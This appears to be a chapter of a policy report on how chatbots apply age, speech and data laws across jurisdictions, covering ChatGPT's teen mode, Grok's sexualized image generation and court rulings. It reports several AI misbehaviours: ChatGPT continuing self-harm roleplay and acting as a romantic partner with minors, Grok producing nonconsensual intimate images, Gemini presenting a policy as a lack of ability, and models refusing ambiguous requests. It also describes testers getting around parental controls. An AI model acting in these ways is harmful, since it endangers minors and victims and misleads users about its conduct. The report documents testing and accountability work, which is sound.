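A model can score well on one country's rules without adapting to the user's location. Cui, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China's AI-Generated Content Regulations*, asked 20 models 2,303 questions in Chinese. Most came from an existing Chinese safety benchmark, and the researchers added 203 about China's constitution. They scored six dimensions, including constitutional compliance, "core socialist values", discrimination and commercial violations.

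Three AI judges voted on whether each answer complied with the rules and, separately, whether it was a refusal. Legal experts also labeled 249 of the answers, and the judges' verdicts on compliance matched theirs 98.8% of the time.

International models often complied too. Claude 4.5 did so in 98.3% of cases and GPT-5.1 in 95.7%, compared with 98.0% for the Chinese model Qwen3. Five of the 11 international models met the researchers' threshold. Chinese models complied more on average in all six dimensions. The gaps were largest on the constitution and core socialist values and much smaller on commercial rules.

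These results don't show that Claude or GPT-5.1 switched to Chinese rules. Many of the questions concern things a company would restrict anywhere, such as using false information to ruin a competitor's reputation. A model can also comply by refusing, and Cui and colleagues attribute some of the high scores to models refusing ambiguous requests.

Compliance also did not guarantee good legal reasoning in a second experiment. The researchers gave ten models the full text of the constitution and told them to base their answers on it. DeepSeek-7B and Gemini 2.5 Pro had complied with the rules at similar rates (86.4% and 84.2%), but DeepSeek-7B scored only 30% for applying constitutional principles to the situation, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 98%.

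The benchmark also doesn't test users outside China, so a model that applied Chinese rules to everyone would get the same score as one that applied them only to users in China. A model could plausibly apply them everywhere, since copies of Chinese models still refuse some China-related requests wherever they run.

Suppose China forbids all of 100 test requests, while Germany forbids 90 and permits the other ten. A model that refuses everything scores 100% on the Chinese rules and 90% on the German ones without ever changing its answer. Its failure to switch shows only in the ten requests on which the laws differ, none of which it gets right in both countries. *CrossLex* comes close to testing for this because it keeps the facts the same and changes the country, but the models it tests only answer questions about the law. To test switching, researchers would have to give a model the same task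 in both places and check whether it does the task only where the law allows it.

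## How are age rules applied, and do they protect the minors they cover?

An age rule can fail to protect a teenager if the system mistakes her for an adult and so never applies the rule, or if it correctly identifies her as a minor but still does what the rule forbids. A stricter age check would fix only the first problem. A child-safety group found both problems when it tested ChatGPT in 2026.

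### What the laws require

California's governor signed SB 1119, called Adam's Law, on September 10, 2026. Legislators named it after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died in 2025 after "coaching by ChatGPT", according to *A Victory for Children*, from Senator Steve Padilla's office. The law applies to companion chatbots, which it defines by what they can do, so a company can't avoid the law by marketing its product as a general assistant. A chatbot counts if it responds in a humanlike way, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. In *Adam's Law*, the lawyers Eichen and Leong (2026) expect this definition to cover some general-purpose chatbots.

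A company must either determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. In an app, the company can rely on the phone's operating system, which another California law requires to ask for the user's age at setup and pass on one of four brackets (under 13, 13–15, 16–17, or 18 and over). In a web browser, where that information may be missing, the company must meet a stricter standard. Under the state attorney general's draft of that standard, the company could use facial age estimates, government ID or cryptographic proofs of age, but not a typed birthday. A 14-year-old who set up her own phone with a false age could therefore pass as an adult in the app but still face a check on the website.

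Most of the duties toward children start on July 1, 2027. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) requires default settings that turn off push notifications and memory between conversations, and that limit a child to one hour per session and two hours per day. Only a parent can change these settings. The company must also take "reasonable measures" to prevent 14 kinds of behavior, such as encouraging a child to drink alcohol, simulating romantic interest or claiming to have emotions. Fines run up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one.

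The same law repeals California's existing duties toward users known to be minors, including a reminder every three hours to take a break. It sets no later date for the repeal, so the repeal appears to take effect on January 1, 2027, six months before most of the replacement duties.

Colorado's law also starts on January 1, 2027, and has a broader definition, covering AI services that are open to the public and primarily simulate human conversation, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements*. Companies must use commercially reasonable or generally accepted methods to estimate the age of anyone who has or opens an account. A later note from the Colorado General Assembly (2026) lists duties toward minors, such as telling them they are talking to an AI. Under the state's draft rules from August, a company could not rely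 on self-declaration alone or make government ID the only method, and it would have to reassess a user's age when new signals suggested a different one, as the law firm Seyfarth explains in *Colorado Releases Proposed Rules for Its AI and Chatbot Safety Laws* (2026).

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has gone to court instead. He sued OpenAI, and on September 28, 2026 he asked for a temporary injunction that would keep minors off ChatGPT while the case proceeds. Scribner (2026), in *How states could effectively ban ChatGPT*, notes that OpenAI could respond to such an order by changing ChatGPT nationwide or only in Florida. The California and Florida approaches would give a 15-year-old different answers to the same harmless request:

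- R(help with homework, California, 13–17) = {help, within the time limits}
- R(help with homework, Florida under the requested order, 13–17) = {decline}

The European Union's AI Act bans systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age in ways likely to cause significant harm, but it doesn't specify how chatbot companies should establish a user's age. In *Mandate age checks on AI chatbots to protect minors*, Koh (2026) reports that since April 2026, app stores in Singapore have had to stop users under 18 from downloading some apps, such as those with sexual content. The stores can check age using identity documents, credit cards, face scans or patterns of online activity. Koh argues that Singapore should require age checks for chatbots too.

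### How OpenAI decides who is a minor

OpenAI's process has four steps.

1. **Stated age.** ChatGPT asks for the user's age when someone creates an account. The terms exclude children under 13, and users who say they are 13 to 17 get the teen experience.
2. **Prediction.** A model estimates whether an account that claims to be an adult's really belongs to a minor. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) announced this on January 20 and said the European Union would follow within weeks. The model considers how long the account has existed, when and how the person uses it, and the stated age. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, a help page, adds the general topics of conversation.
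3. **Teen experience.** If the model predicts a minor, the account moves into ChatGPT for Teens, and the user gets an email and a prompt to verify their age.
4. **Verification.** An adult can leave the teen experience by proving their age to Persona, an outside company.

ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI launched in August 2026, uses the same model as the adult version. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes it as a collection of settings, prompts, classifiers and interface features. The teen version reduces graphic violence, dangerous viral challenges, content that promotes extreme dieting, and sexual, romantic or violent roleplay.

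Depending on the country, Persona may ask for a live selfie, a government ID or both. The help page lists Italy as a country where it may ask for both. Persona deletes the images within seven days. OpenAI receives a date of birth or an age estimate, but not the selfie or the ID.

Even the Italian check can't establish who normally uses the account. If a 20-year-old shows his face and passport on his younger sister's account, he could pass the check because both are genuine. OpenAI stops running age prediction on an account after verification, so it wouldn't detect the mistake from her later behavior.

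The process also depends on people having accounts. Koh points out that people can use ChatGPT without registering and can start a conversation with Google's Gemini without a Google account. Anthropic requires an account and disables those it identifies as belonging to minors. Character.AI, a service for talking to fictional characters, has banned open-ended chats for users under 18 since 2025. A teenager excluded from one service can therefore try another.

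### How prediction errors add up

Suppose a company has 10,000 accounts in one state, and 1,000 of them belong to minors. Its age predictor correctly flags 90% of the minors and wrongly flags 5% of the adults. It therefore flags 900 minors and 450 adults, so a third of the flagged accounts belong to adults. It misses the other 100 minors.

More generally, if *m* is the share of accounts that belong to minors, *d* the share of minors the predictor detects and *f* the share of adults it wrongly flags, then

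share of flagged accounts that are minors' = m × d / (m × d + (1 − m) × f)

With the numbers above, this is 0.09 / 0.135, or 67%. If only 2% of accounts belonged to minors, the same predictor would be right about only 27% of the accounts it flagged. A company can flag fewer adults by demanding stronger evidence, but will then miss more minors. OpenAI's *Building towards age prediction* says the company puts teenagers' safety ahead of privacy and freedom when these principles conflict.

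That preference has a drawback for adults. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported complaints from adult subscribers who had been put in the teen experience. One wrote that they would cancel and delete their account rather than send a selfie. These complaints don't show how often the predictor is wrong, and the Youth AI Safety Institute found that OpenAI had published no safety data for individual features.

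Location errors make the results worse if the rule applies in only one state. Suppose the company has another 90,000 accounts elsewhere, also with 10% minors. It correctly places 80% of the users who are in the state, which is MaxMind's estimate for US states, and wrongly places 2% of everyone else there. Suppose also that age and location errors are unrelated.

| Who has the account | Accounts | Placed in the state | Also flagged as a minor |
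|---|---|---|---|
| Minors in the state | 1,000 | 800 | 720 |
| Adults in the state | 9,000 | 7,200 | 360 |
| Minors elsewhere | 9,000 | 180 | 162 |
| Adults elsewhere | 81,000 | 1,620 | 81 |
| **Total** | **100,000** | **9,800** | **1,323** |

The system now misses 280 of the 1,000 minors the rule covers, up from 100. It applies the rule to 1,323 accounts, but only 720 of them (54%) belong to minors the rule covers.

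The company could avoid the location error by applying the rule everywhere. OpenAI does something similar with ChatGPT for Teens, which doesn't depend on the user's state. But the location error would return with any duty that only California imposes, such as the one-hour limit, unless OpenAI extended it to teenagers elsewhere.

### Testing whether ChatGPT notices a minor

The Youth AI Safety Institute belongs to Common Sense Media, an American group that advocates for children's safety online. Its testers ran more than 4,000 prompts from July to September 2026, about half before ChatGPT for Teens launched and half after. Most of the accounts gave an age between 13 and 17, so the tests mostly showed how ChatGPT treats users it already regards as minors.

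In a separate test of age prediction, the testers registered several accounts with an age of 19 but behaved like much younger users. Over seven days they sent about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 chats, both during and after school hours. They mentioned puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework, and eventually said that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged this in its replies but never moved the accounts into the teen experience.

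OpenAI told Fried (2026), in *Not safe for kids*, that it deliberately relies on several signals and can take up to two weeks to make a prediction. The seven-day test was too short to rule out a later switch, but it shows that a child can say she is 13 and remain in the adult experience for days. OpenAI says such users get some added protections in the meantime, though weaker than those in ChatGPT for Teens. The testers saw no change.

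OpenAI could turn on the full protections when a user clearly says they are a minor, and let an adult reverse the decision with a selfie. That would fit its promise in January to default to a safer experience when it is unsure of someone's age. It does have a reason not to act on a single sentence, since an adult might type "I'm 13" while writing a story. But waiting makes more sense if wrongly restricting an adult is nearly as harmful as missing a minor, and that view is hard to reconcile with putting teenagers' safety first.

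### Testing how ChatGPT treats known minors

Some protections worked well on accounts where the user gave a teenager's age. ChatGPT refused every explicit request for romantic or sexual roleplay, before and after the launch. It generally didn't provide self-harm methods or extreme diet plans, and clinicians judged much of its advice sound.

It was less reliable at directing teenagers to help. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of the institute's 390 mental-health prompts called for a crisis resource. Testers ran these prompts on accounts registered to 13-year-olds.

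| What the answer included | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A specific kind of medical or mental-health professional | 68% | 58% |
| Any hotline, professional or medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouragement to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

The changes behind these averages differed widely by topic. For suicide and self-harm, the share of answers that named a hotline fell from 88% to 77%. For depression it fell from 63% to 3%, while for substance use it rose from 4% to 58%. ChatGPT never named a hotline for eating disorders, though it gave some resource in 83% of cases after the launch. Chatbot laws in Georgia and Washington extend duties on self-harm to eating disorders, according to the law firm ZwillGen.

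ChatGPT also gave a crisis resource in response to 27 of the 30 prompts about ADHD, though the psychiatrists judged that none of them needed one. Teenagers who get such referrals for everyday problems may stop reading them.

These results don't establish that the teen mode caused the declines. OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds of testing, and the institute didn't measure how consistently its testers scored the answers. The scores after the launch still matter because they describe the product teenagers were using.

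OpenAI says its larger-scale data show an increase in hotline resources displayed to users under 18 during the same period. Both this and the institute's results could be true. For example, if more teenagers talked about suicide, the number of displays could rise even if ChatGPT named a hotline in a smaller share of those conversations. To settle this, OpenAI would have to publish how many conversations called for a hotline.

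ChatGPT also broke some of OpenAI's rules on roleplay and friendship. It said it wouldn't roleplay a person threatening to harm herself with a gun, then continued the scene in the next sentence. It refused overt romance, but when a tester asked "Are you cheating on me?", it answered as a partner would. It told another tester that its favorite color was probably deep blue. When a tester said her friends thought she talked to it too much, it replied that she didn't have to stop.

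California's law will require reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from claiming emotions, simulating romantic interest in a child or encouraging reliance on it for emotional support. Naming a favorite color probably isn't claiming an emotion. Answering as a jealous teenager's boyfriend comes closer to simulating romantic interest, although one bad answer wouldn't prove that OpenAI had failed to take reasonable measures.

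The institute detected no difference between accounts registered to 13-year-olds and those registered to 17-year-olds. California's rules treat the two ages differently, so a single category for everyone aged 13 to 17 won't be enough there. For instance, a parent must be able to block a child under 16 from using the chatbot altogether, and the rules on memory are looser from age 16.

### Parental controls and alerts

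Parents who link their account to a teenager's can set Study Hours, when new chats start in a tutoring mode that offers hints instead of answers. The testers left that mode by deleting "@study" from a message, and ChatGPT then completed every assignment. OpenAI told Fried that this is intentional and that it made Study Hours flexible after consulting teenagers and education experts. The feature works as OpenAI intended, so the dispute is about what the rule should be. Parents who expected that teenagers couldn't leave the tutoring mode may still feel misled.

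Quiet Hours are meant to lock teenagers out of ChatGPT at times the parent chooses, but testers got around them by changing the time zone on the teenager's device. The age rule failed because it relied on a location signal that the user controls, even though the system had the user's age and the parent's chosen hours.

The sharpest disagreement is about alerts to parents. The institute linked more than a dozen new teen accounts to parent accounts. Testers then posed as four teenagers in crisis and talked explicitly about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for anywhere from under five minutes to an hour. No parent account received an alert. In weeks of other testing, the institute received four alerts, two before the launch and two after it.

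The institute concludes that alerts seem to depend on a history of sensitive conversations. OpenAI instead says that alerts start working only about three hours after the accounts are linked. According to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026), OpenAI said that most of the testing may have finished before the parental controls were active. ABC News also notes that Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI and other companies whose products it evaluates.

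The accounts that produced alerts had been in use for weeks, so it's unclear whether their long history mattered or the time the link had had to become active. The new accounts are better evidence, because some had been linked for more than three hours and still produced no alert. Fowler (2026), writing for the institute in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, says it saw failures "well beyond that window". The institute doesn't say how many accounts had these failures. It could settle the question by linking new accounts, leaving them unused for a day and then repeating the same conversations.

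Even if OpenAI is right about the delay, a parent who links an account because of an emergency gets no alerts for the first three hours. OpenAI mentioned the delay on its help page only after the tests.

Under California's law, a company that concludes a child is in real and immediate danger of suicide or self-harm has to alert a linked parent, offer the child a direct connection to a crisis line, or do both. A tester who checked only for alerts to parents could therefore report a violation where the company had lawfully offered the crisis line instead.

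### Would excluding minors work better?

Common Sense Media wants OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until independent tests show that the safeguards work, and Florida asked the court to bar them during its lawsuit. For a teenager who gives her real age, exclusion would prevent all the bad answers described above. It would also stop her from getting help with algebra and give her a strong reason to lie about her age. If she registered as a 19-year-old, she would get the adult version, and the institute's test suggests that she could keep using it for at least a week.

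The institute would treat everyone as a minor until they prove otherwise. That would catch many of the teenagers who lie, but it would also require far more adults to show their face or ID. In the example with 10,000 accounts, the predictor sends 450 adults to verification and misses 100 minors. Catching those 100 would mean checking every one of the 9,000 adults who wanted the full version.

Zhang Renwen, a communication researcher in Singapore whom Koh quotes, proposes making youth safety filters the default for all users. Adults would lose little from better crisis referrals, and misjudging a user's age would matter less. California's law permits this approach, but the defaults for children include the two-hour daily limit, which the company can lift only if it actually knows that the user is an adult. A company that chose this option to avoid age checks would still have to check any adult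 who wanted more time.

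## How are speech laws applied, and do the restrictions hold?

Most speech laws apply to adults as well as minors, so a system that follows one needs to know the right location more than the right age. But the person who asks for a picture, the person it shows and the people who see it may all be in different places. Courts had to decide which location mattered for websites long before they had to for chatbots.

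### What courts decided about websites

In 2000, a Paris court ordered Yahoo to stop people in France from reaching auctions of Nazi memorabilia on its American site. French law prohibited displaying such objects, while American law protected it. Yahoo objected that it couldn't tell where its visitors were. Experts told the court that IP addresses would identify about 70% of French users, and that asking visitors to declare their nationality would raise the figure to about 90%. The judge accepted this method and threatened fines of 100,000 francs a day. Yahoo soon banned most Nazi items from its auctions worldwide, though it denied that the ruling was the reason. It also asked American courts to declare the order unenforceable, but an appeals court dismissed the case in 2006 without deciding whether it was.

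In 2019, the EU's highest court decided *Google v CNIL*, in which the French data protection authority wanted Google to remove certain search results about individuals from every version of its search engine. The court held that EU law required Google to remove the results only from its versions for EU countries, and to prevent or seriously discourage people in the EU from finding the links through other versions. It also held that EU law did not stop a national authority from ordering worldwide removal after weighing privacy against freedom of information.

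*Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook* concerned a post that called an Austrian politician a "corrupt oaf". The court held that EU law allowed a national court to order Facebook to remove the post worldwide, within the limits of international law. The order could also cover identical posts and posts with an equivalent meaning, but only if Facebook could find them without making its own legal assessment of each one.

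After these cases, blocking content locally was the usual remedy in Europe, but a national court could sometimes go further.

### What changes when the system makes the content?

In all three cases, someone other than the company had already written the content, so a court could point to the post or the link. A chatbot produces something new for each request, so a court can only describe what the chatbot must not produce. The company then has to judge every request for itself, a kind of judgment the EU court did not require of Facebook.

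Local blocking also achieves less for a chatbot than for a social network. If Facebook hides a post in Austria, Austrians won't see it on Facebook, whoever wrote it. But when a chatbot refuses to make a picture for Austrians, someone in another country can still make it and post it where Austrians will see it.

A company whose chatbot creates harmful content has a weaker claim to be a mere host. *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content* (Jahangir, 2026) points to the EU court's *Russmedia* judgment of December 2025, which made platforms share responsibility under data protection law for sensitive personal data in their users' posts. The company in that case, Russmedia, had only hosted the harmful content.

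Some laws nevertheless cover services that host content better than the AI systems that generate it. Ofcom (2026), Britain's communications regulator, explained that the country's Online Safety Act doesn't cover a chatbot that only talks to one user at a time, doesn't search the web and can't produce pornography. Ofcom could therefore investigate the social network X for spreading an illegal picture, but it could not investigate the creation of the same picture by the standalone version of Grok, the chatbot made by X's sister company xAI.

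### What X announced about Grok

In late December 2025, X began letting users edit photos on the network with Grok, and many used it to undress the people in them. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to depict children. X limited the feature to paying users on January 9, and over the following two days Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok.

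On January 14, X announced two rules, which Kapoor (2026) quoted in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*. The first barred the Grok account on X from editing images of real people into revealing clothing such as bikinis. The second was a geoblock on generating images of real people in such clothing "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal". In the notation for conditional rules:

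- R(edit a real person into revealing clothing, anywhere, any age) = {decline}
- R(generate a real person in revealing clothing, places where this is illegal, any age) = {decline}

The first rule covered only the Grok account, which answers users in public posts. The second covered that account and "Grok in X", X's built-in chat feature. X didn't mention Grok's own website or app in either rule. It also didn't name the jurisdictions, so a user who got no picture couldn't tell whether a local law was the reason.

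### Did the restrictions work in January?

Reporters found open routes within a day. The table shows which product each tester used and where they were.

| Tester and date | Product | Location | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurtenbach, January 15 | "Edit image" button on X, Grok website and app | Not stated | Editing tool still open to free users |
| Kurtenbach, January 15 | Free account, product not stated | California | Images of people in bikinis |
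| WIRED, mid-January | Grok website, free accounts | UK and US | Clothing removed from photos |
| Reuters, January 14–16 | Grok chatbot | UK and US | Sexualized images for 45 of 55 prompts |
| Reuters, January 27–28 | Grok chatbot | UK and US | Sexualized images for 29 of 43 prompts |

The first two results come from Kurtenbach's (2026) Associated Press article, *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal*. Reporters tested the website for WIRED's *Elon Musk’s Grok ‘Undressing’ Problem Isn’t Fixed*, and a researcher at the Paris nonprofit AI Forensics said he could still generate photorealistic nudity there in ways that Grok on X no longer allowed.

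The largest test was in Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026). Nine reporters uploaded clothed photos of themselves and each other and asked for sexualized or humiliating versions, often adding that the person hadn't consented. According to the fuller account in the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*, Grok complied in 17 cases after a reporter said the pictures would be used to degrade someone. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused the same or nearly the same prompts. Grok complied with 82% of prompts in the first round and 67% in the second, but with so few prompts the drop could be chance.

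These tests show that the restrictions X announced left most of Grok unrestricted, but not that the geoblock failed. The geoblock fails only if a product it covers produces output that is illegal where the user is, and no test in the table clearly meets both conditions.

The geoblock did not cover the website, whatever the local law. A Dutch court later found that the "Edit image" button on X sent users to the Grok app or website. The British tests also took place before February 6, when, Ofcom noted, it became unlawful to create or request an intimate image of an adult without consent. Sharing one was already an offense. In the United States, the federal Take It Down Act makes it a crime to publish nonconsensual intimate images, but *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* notes that people typically read "intimate" to mean nude. The Reuters reporters neither requested nor received full nudity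 in their tests.

A proper test of the geoblock would make the same request to Grok in X from two places, one where making the image was already illegal and one where it was legal. The Netherlands would have worked as the first place, since Dutch law already prohibited making fake nudes of people without their consent. None of these testers reported such a comparison.

The restrictions had some effect. Reuters found that Grok's public account no longer produced sexualized images in such large numbers. This matters because the account posted its images directly to a feed that anyone could read.

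Grok gave users little explanation when it declined a request. It called the request inappropriate in only seven of the 24 cases where the reporters got no sexualized image. In the other cases, it sometimes gave no reply, a generic error message or a picture of someone else. The two refusals that Reuters quoted mentioned consent and inappropriate content, not the law. A notice like the one OpenAI promises when it omits content for legal reasons would have let the reporters know whether the geoblock had stopped their requests.

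### The Amsterdam ruling

Offlimits, a Dutch foundation that fights online sexual abuse, sued xAI and two X companies in February. The companies' lawyers replied in a letter on March 6 that "stringent technical safeguards" had applied worldwide since at least January 20 to Grok in X, the Grok account and the chatbot on the Grok website. By this account, xAI no longer relied on a geoblock and applied the same rule to everyone.

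In the second Reuters round, a week after January 20, Grok still complied with two-thirds of the prompts. If the reporters used the website or X, the safeguards were not working as described. The result doesn't contradict the letter if they used the app, because the letter left the app out, an omission the Dutch judge also noticed.

Offlimits ran its own test on March 9, in which Grok used one photo of a real man to make a video of him undressing, without checking whether he had agreed. The same day, the companies' lawyers repeated their request for details of any such failure. They later said they had tried the foundation's prompts on Grok in X and that it had refused. Both results could be correct if Offlimits used another version of Grok, or if Grok refuses on some attempts and complies on others.

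In the Amsterdam District Court's *Interim Judgement* (2026), the judge found that the companies had not shown their safeguards to be effective and that Offlimits had raised reasonable doubt, so he didn't have to decide which explanation was right. He also saw a contradiction in the companies' defense, since they said it was impossible to make child sexual abuse material with Grok but also that nobody could guarantee full compliance. xAI argued that users make the pictures and Grok is only their tool. The judge answered that xAI controls what Grok can do and is therefore the right party to prevent unlawful images, whether or not it is also liable for them.

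His order of March 26 uses different locations for different content:

| Who must comply | Undressing real people without consent | Child sexual abuse material |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | Banned if the person lives in the Netherlands | Banned in the Netherlands |
| X's Irish company, which runs X in Europe | May not offer Grok on X while xAI breaks the ban | May not offer Grok on X while xAI breaks the ban |
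| X's American company | May not offer Grok on X while xAI breaks the ban | No order |

Each company risks a penalty of €100,000 a day, up to €10 million. The American company runs X outside Europe, so the judge had to explain why a Dutch court could restrict it. He reasoned that if someone abroad distributes a picture of a Dutch resident undressed, the damage still occurs in the Netherlands. This reasoning did not cover sexual images of fictional children distributed abroad, because they depict no one who lives in the country.

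The Amsterdam court's order against using Grok to undress people in photos protects only people who live in the Netherlands. *The Amsterdam District Court issued an immediate ban on Grok-generated sexual deepfakes* (Golunova, 2026) presents it as a ban in the Netherlands. The foundation Offlimits (2026) says it applies worldwide, because Grok doesn't check where the people in photos live and so can't offer the function anywhere without risking a breach. Offlimits is right about the practical effect, but if xAI could reliably recognize photos of Dutch residents, it could comply by refusing only those.

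### Where the case stands in December 2026

Later evidence suggests that the problem shrank but did not end. In June, Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reported a WIRED investigation that found Grok's website still hosted dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician. Their presence on the site doesn't show when users made them or where those users were. Guides to getting around the restrictions were also circulating publicly.

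Regulators have been slower than the Dutch court. Ofcom opened its investigation of X on January 12. Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok* (2026) describes Ofcom's plan to test X and Grok on X in February and March, using its own accounts and devices. The October update to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026) reported no results from those tests and no finding on Grok. Ofcom had narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content. During the investigation, it found that some unverified accounts could reach age-restricted pornography on X, and X fixed the problem.

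The European Commission's investigation, which began on January 26, is also undecided. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that X had filed three annual reports on the risks of its service without assessing Grok in any of them. She argues that the law required X to include Grok because it is either part of X or closely enough related to it. An EU ban on AI tools that digitally undress people took effect in the first week of December. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed a new rule or only had to enforce its existing ones.

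Minnesota was the first US state to prohibit websites and apps from letting users make fake nudes of identifiable people without consent. xAI is challenging the law in court, arguing that it is too broad and violates the constitutional right to free speech. PCWPlus' *Nem sikerült felfüggesztenie az xAI-nak Minnesota szexuális deepfake-eket tiltó törvényét* reported in September that a federal judge had refused to suspend the law, in force since August 1, while the case continues. The refusal leaves the constitutional question open. A geoblock for Minnesota alone would be unreliable because IP addresses often point to the wrong state.

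Virginia and Oregon sued on November 23 under their consumer protection laws. According to AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images made with AI* (2026), Virginia alleges that X's January statements about its new restrictions were misleading, because users could still make the same images in the app and on the website. To win on this point, Virginia has to show that the announcement gave consumers a false impression of what X had restricted, but it doesn't have to prove that the geoblock malfunctioned. xAI, which now calls itself SpaceX Super Intelligence, says it adjusts its protections as abusers change tactics and acts against users who try to break them. No court has ruled on either state's claims.

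### Whose location should count?

The day after X announced the geoblock, Rachel Morrogh of the Dublin Rape Crisis Centre raised two objections, reported in the Law Society Gazette's *X’s Grok restrictions ‘a smokescreen’* (2026). She said that users in other countries could presumably still alter pictures of people in countries where this is illegal, and that users inside those countries could get around the block with a VPN.

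Her first objection would hold even if every location signal were accurate. Suppose the Netherlands prohibits undressing people in photos and another country doesn't. A geoblock based on the user's location and a rule based on the depicted person's home give different results in two of the four possible cases, when the user is in one country and the depicted person lives in the other.

| User is in | Person in the photo lives in | Geoblock by user | Rule by depicted person |
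|---|---|---|---|
| The Netherlands | The Netherlands | Declines | Declines |
| The Netherlands | The other country | Declines | Makes the image |
| The other country | The Netherlands | Makes the image | Declines |
| The other country | The other country | Makes the image | Makes the image |

The third row is Morrogh's case. Dutch law protects the woman in the photo, but the geoblock doesn't depend on where she lives. The second row is the reverse case, which the Amsterdam order on real people doesn't cover, though other Dutch law might.

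To satisfy both laws, the system may do only what both permit, which is the overlap of R(q, *j* of the user, *a*) and R(q, *j* of the depicted person, *a*). This requires the depicted person's location, which the deployed system has almost no way to get. The user's IP address doesn't show where the person in a photo lives. To find out, xAI would have to identify her by her face and look up her address, which would itself seriously invade her privacy.

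The system could still use the earlier threshold for uncertain cases and refuse when p > S / (M + S). Here *p* is the chance that the law protects the person in the photo, *M* is the harm of undressing a protected person, and *S* is the harm of refusing a lawful edit, such as showing a consenting adult how a swimsuit would look on them. About 18 million of the world's 8 billion people live in the Netherlands. If photos came evenly from everyone, *p* for Dutch law alone would be about 0.2%, and refusing worldwide would make sense only if *M* were more than about 440 times *S*. But many countries have similar laws. If 40% of the people in photos lived in those countries, *M* would only have to be more than 1.5 times *S*, which it plainly is when someone is undressed without consent.

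A worldwide bar on such edits is therefore better than a geoblock. It protects people wherever the user is, can't be evaded with a VPN, and takes little away from lawful users. xAI said it had adopted a worldwide bar by January 20, so the remaining dispute in its case is whether the bar works.

The same reasoning would be dangerous for political speech. If the depicted person's location decided which law applied, Thailand's ban on insulting the king would protect him from a user in Sweden. The Austrian politician's case comes close to this, because an insult that broke Austrian law could disappear for readers in countries where it was lawful. Wrongful refusals also do far more harm here, since voters need to be able to criticize people in power. For political speech, the user's location should decide which law applies, or the reader's location if the system publishes the answer. Ofcom took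 a similar view of publication when it announced its investigation, saying that platforms could protect people in the UK without hiding content from users elsewhere (reprinted by nen.press in *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery*).

Some requests belong to both categories. A fake nude of a president can be both sexual abuse and political satire. A company that bars it everywhere is judging the value of the speech, which it can't do from a location signal.

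### Elections, insults and Holocaust denial

Other governments have objected to chatbots' written answers. In February 2024, a user in India asked Google's Gemini whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist. Gemini replied that critics had accused him of pursuing policies that some experts called fascist. A minister said the answer broke India's internet rules and criminal law. The government then told companies to get permission before offering untested models, but dropped that requirement two weeks later.

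Google announced in March 2024 that its existing restriction on Gemini's answers about elections applied in India. It cited caution, not a legal order, and introduced similar limits in other countries with elections that year. When asked about a candidate, Gemini replied that it was still learning how to answer and suggested a Google search. Users could see that they hadn't got an answer, but the reply deflected by presenting a policy as a lack of ability. The restriction also covered basic facts about candidates, which no law in India or the United States prohibits sharing.

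In Turkey, insulting the president is a crime that carries up to four years in prison. After an update in July 2025, Grok wrote vulgar replies about President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. A court in Ankara ordered some of its posts blocked, and prosecutors opened an investigation. As in the older cases, the court could identify existing posts to block, because Grok had published its answers on X. When X withholds a post in one country, it normally shows users there a notice that cites a legal demand. The notice covers only what Grok has already written, so people in Turkey can't learn from it what Grok will decline to write in future.

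In November 2025, Grok wrote in French that the gas chambers at Auschwitz were for disinfection, a standard claim of Holocaust deniers. Holocaust denial is a crime in France, and Paris prosecutors added the post to an existing investigation of X. They searched the company's French offices in February 2026. Grok later posted a correction. The remedy was an accurate answer for all users, so there was no restriction to announce to users in France.

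A company can follow France's law on Holocaust denial without knowing where its users are, because a truthful account of Auschwitz is lawful in both Paris and Ohio. It does need to know their location to follow Turkey's law on insults, which may punish harsh opinions of a president that users in other countries are free to ask for.

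## How are data laws applied, and which of their effects can be seen from outside?

Data laws mostly govern what a company does with a conversation after the chatbot has replied. A user in Paris and a user in Ohio can get the same answer to the same question, but the company may have to get the Parisian's consent before training on her chat, delete it if she asks, and protect it if it goes to an American server. Her rights come mainly from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. The reply looks the same whether or not the company respects those rights, so a test like the one reporters ran on Grok would miss most violations.

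### Where do companies carry out these duties?

| Duty | Example | Where the company carries it out |
|---|---|---|
| Consent for training | Belgium's regulator requires explicit consent for sensitive chats | A setting in the app and a filter on the training data |
| Deletion and correction | People in the EU can ask a company to erase or correct data about them | Databases, the model's answers or, rarely, the weights |
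| Storage within a region | Russia requires companies to keep its citizens' data on servers in Russia | Infrastructure |
| Limits on memory | California will require memory to be off by default for children | The app, with effects on the answers |
| Limits on biometric features | Illinois and Texas restrict the storage of face geometry | The app or the terms of use |

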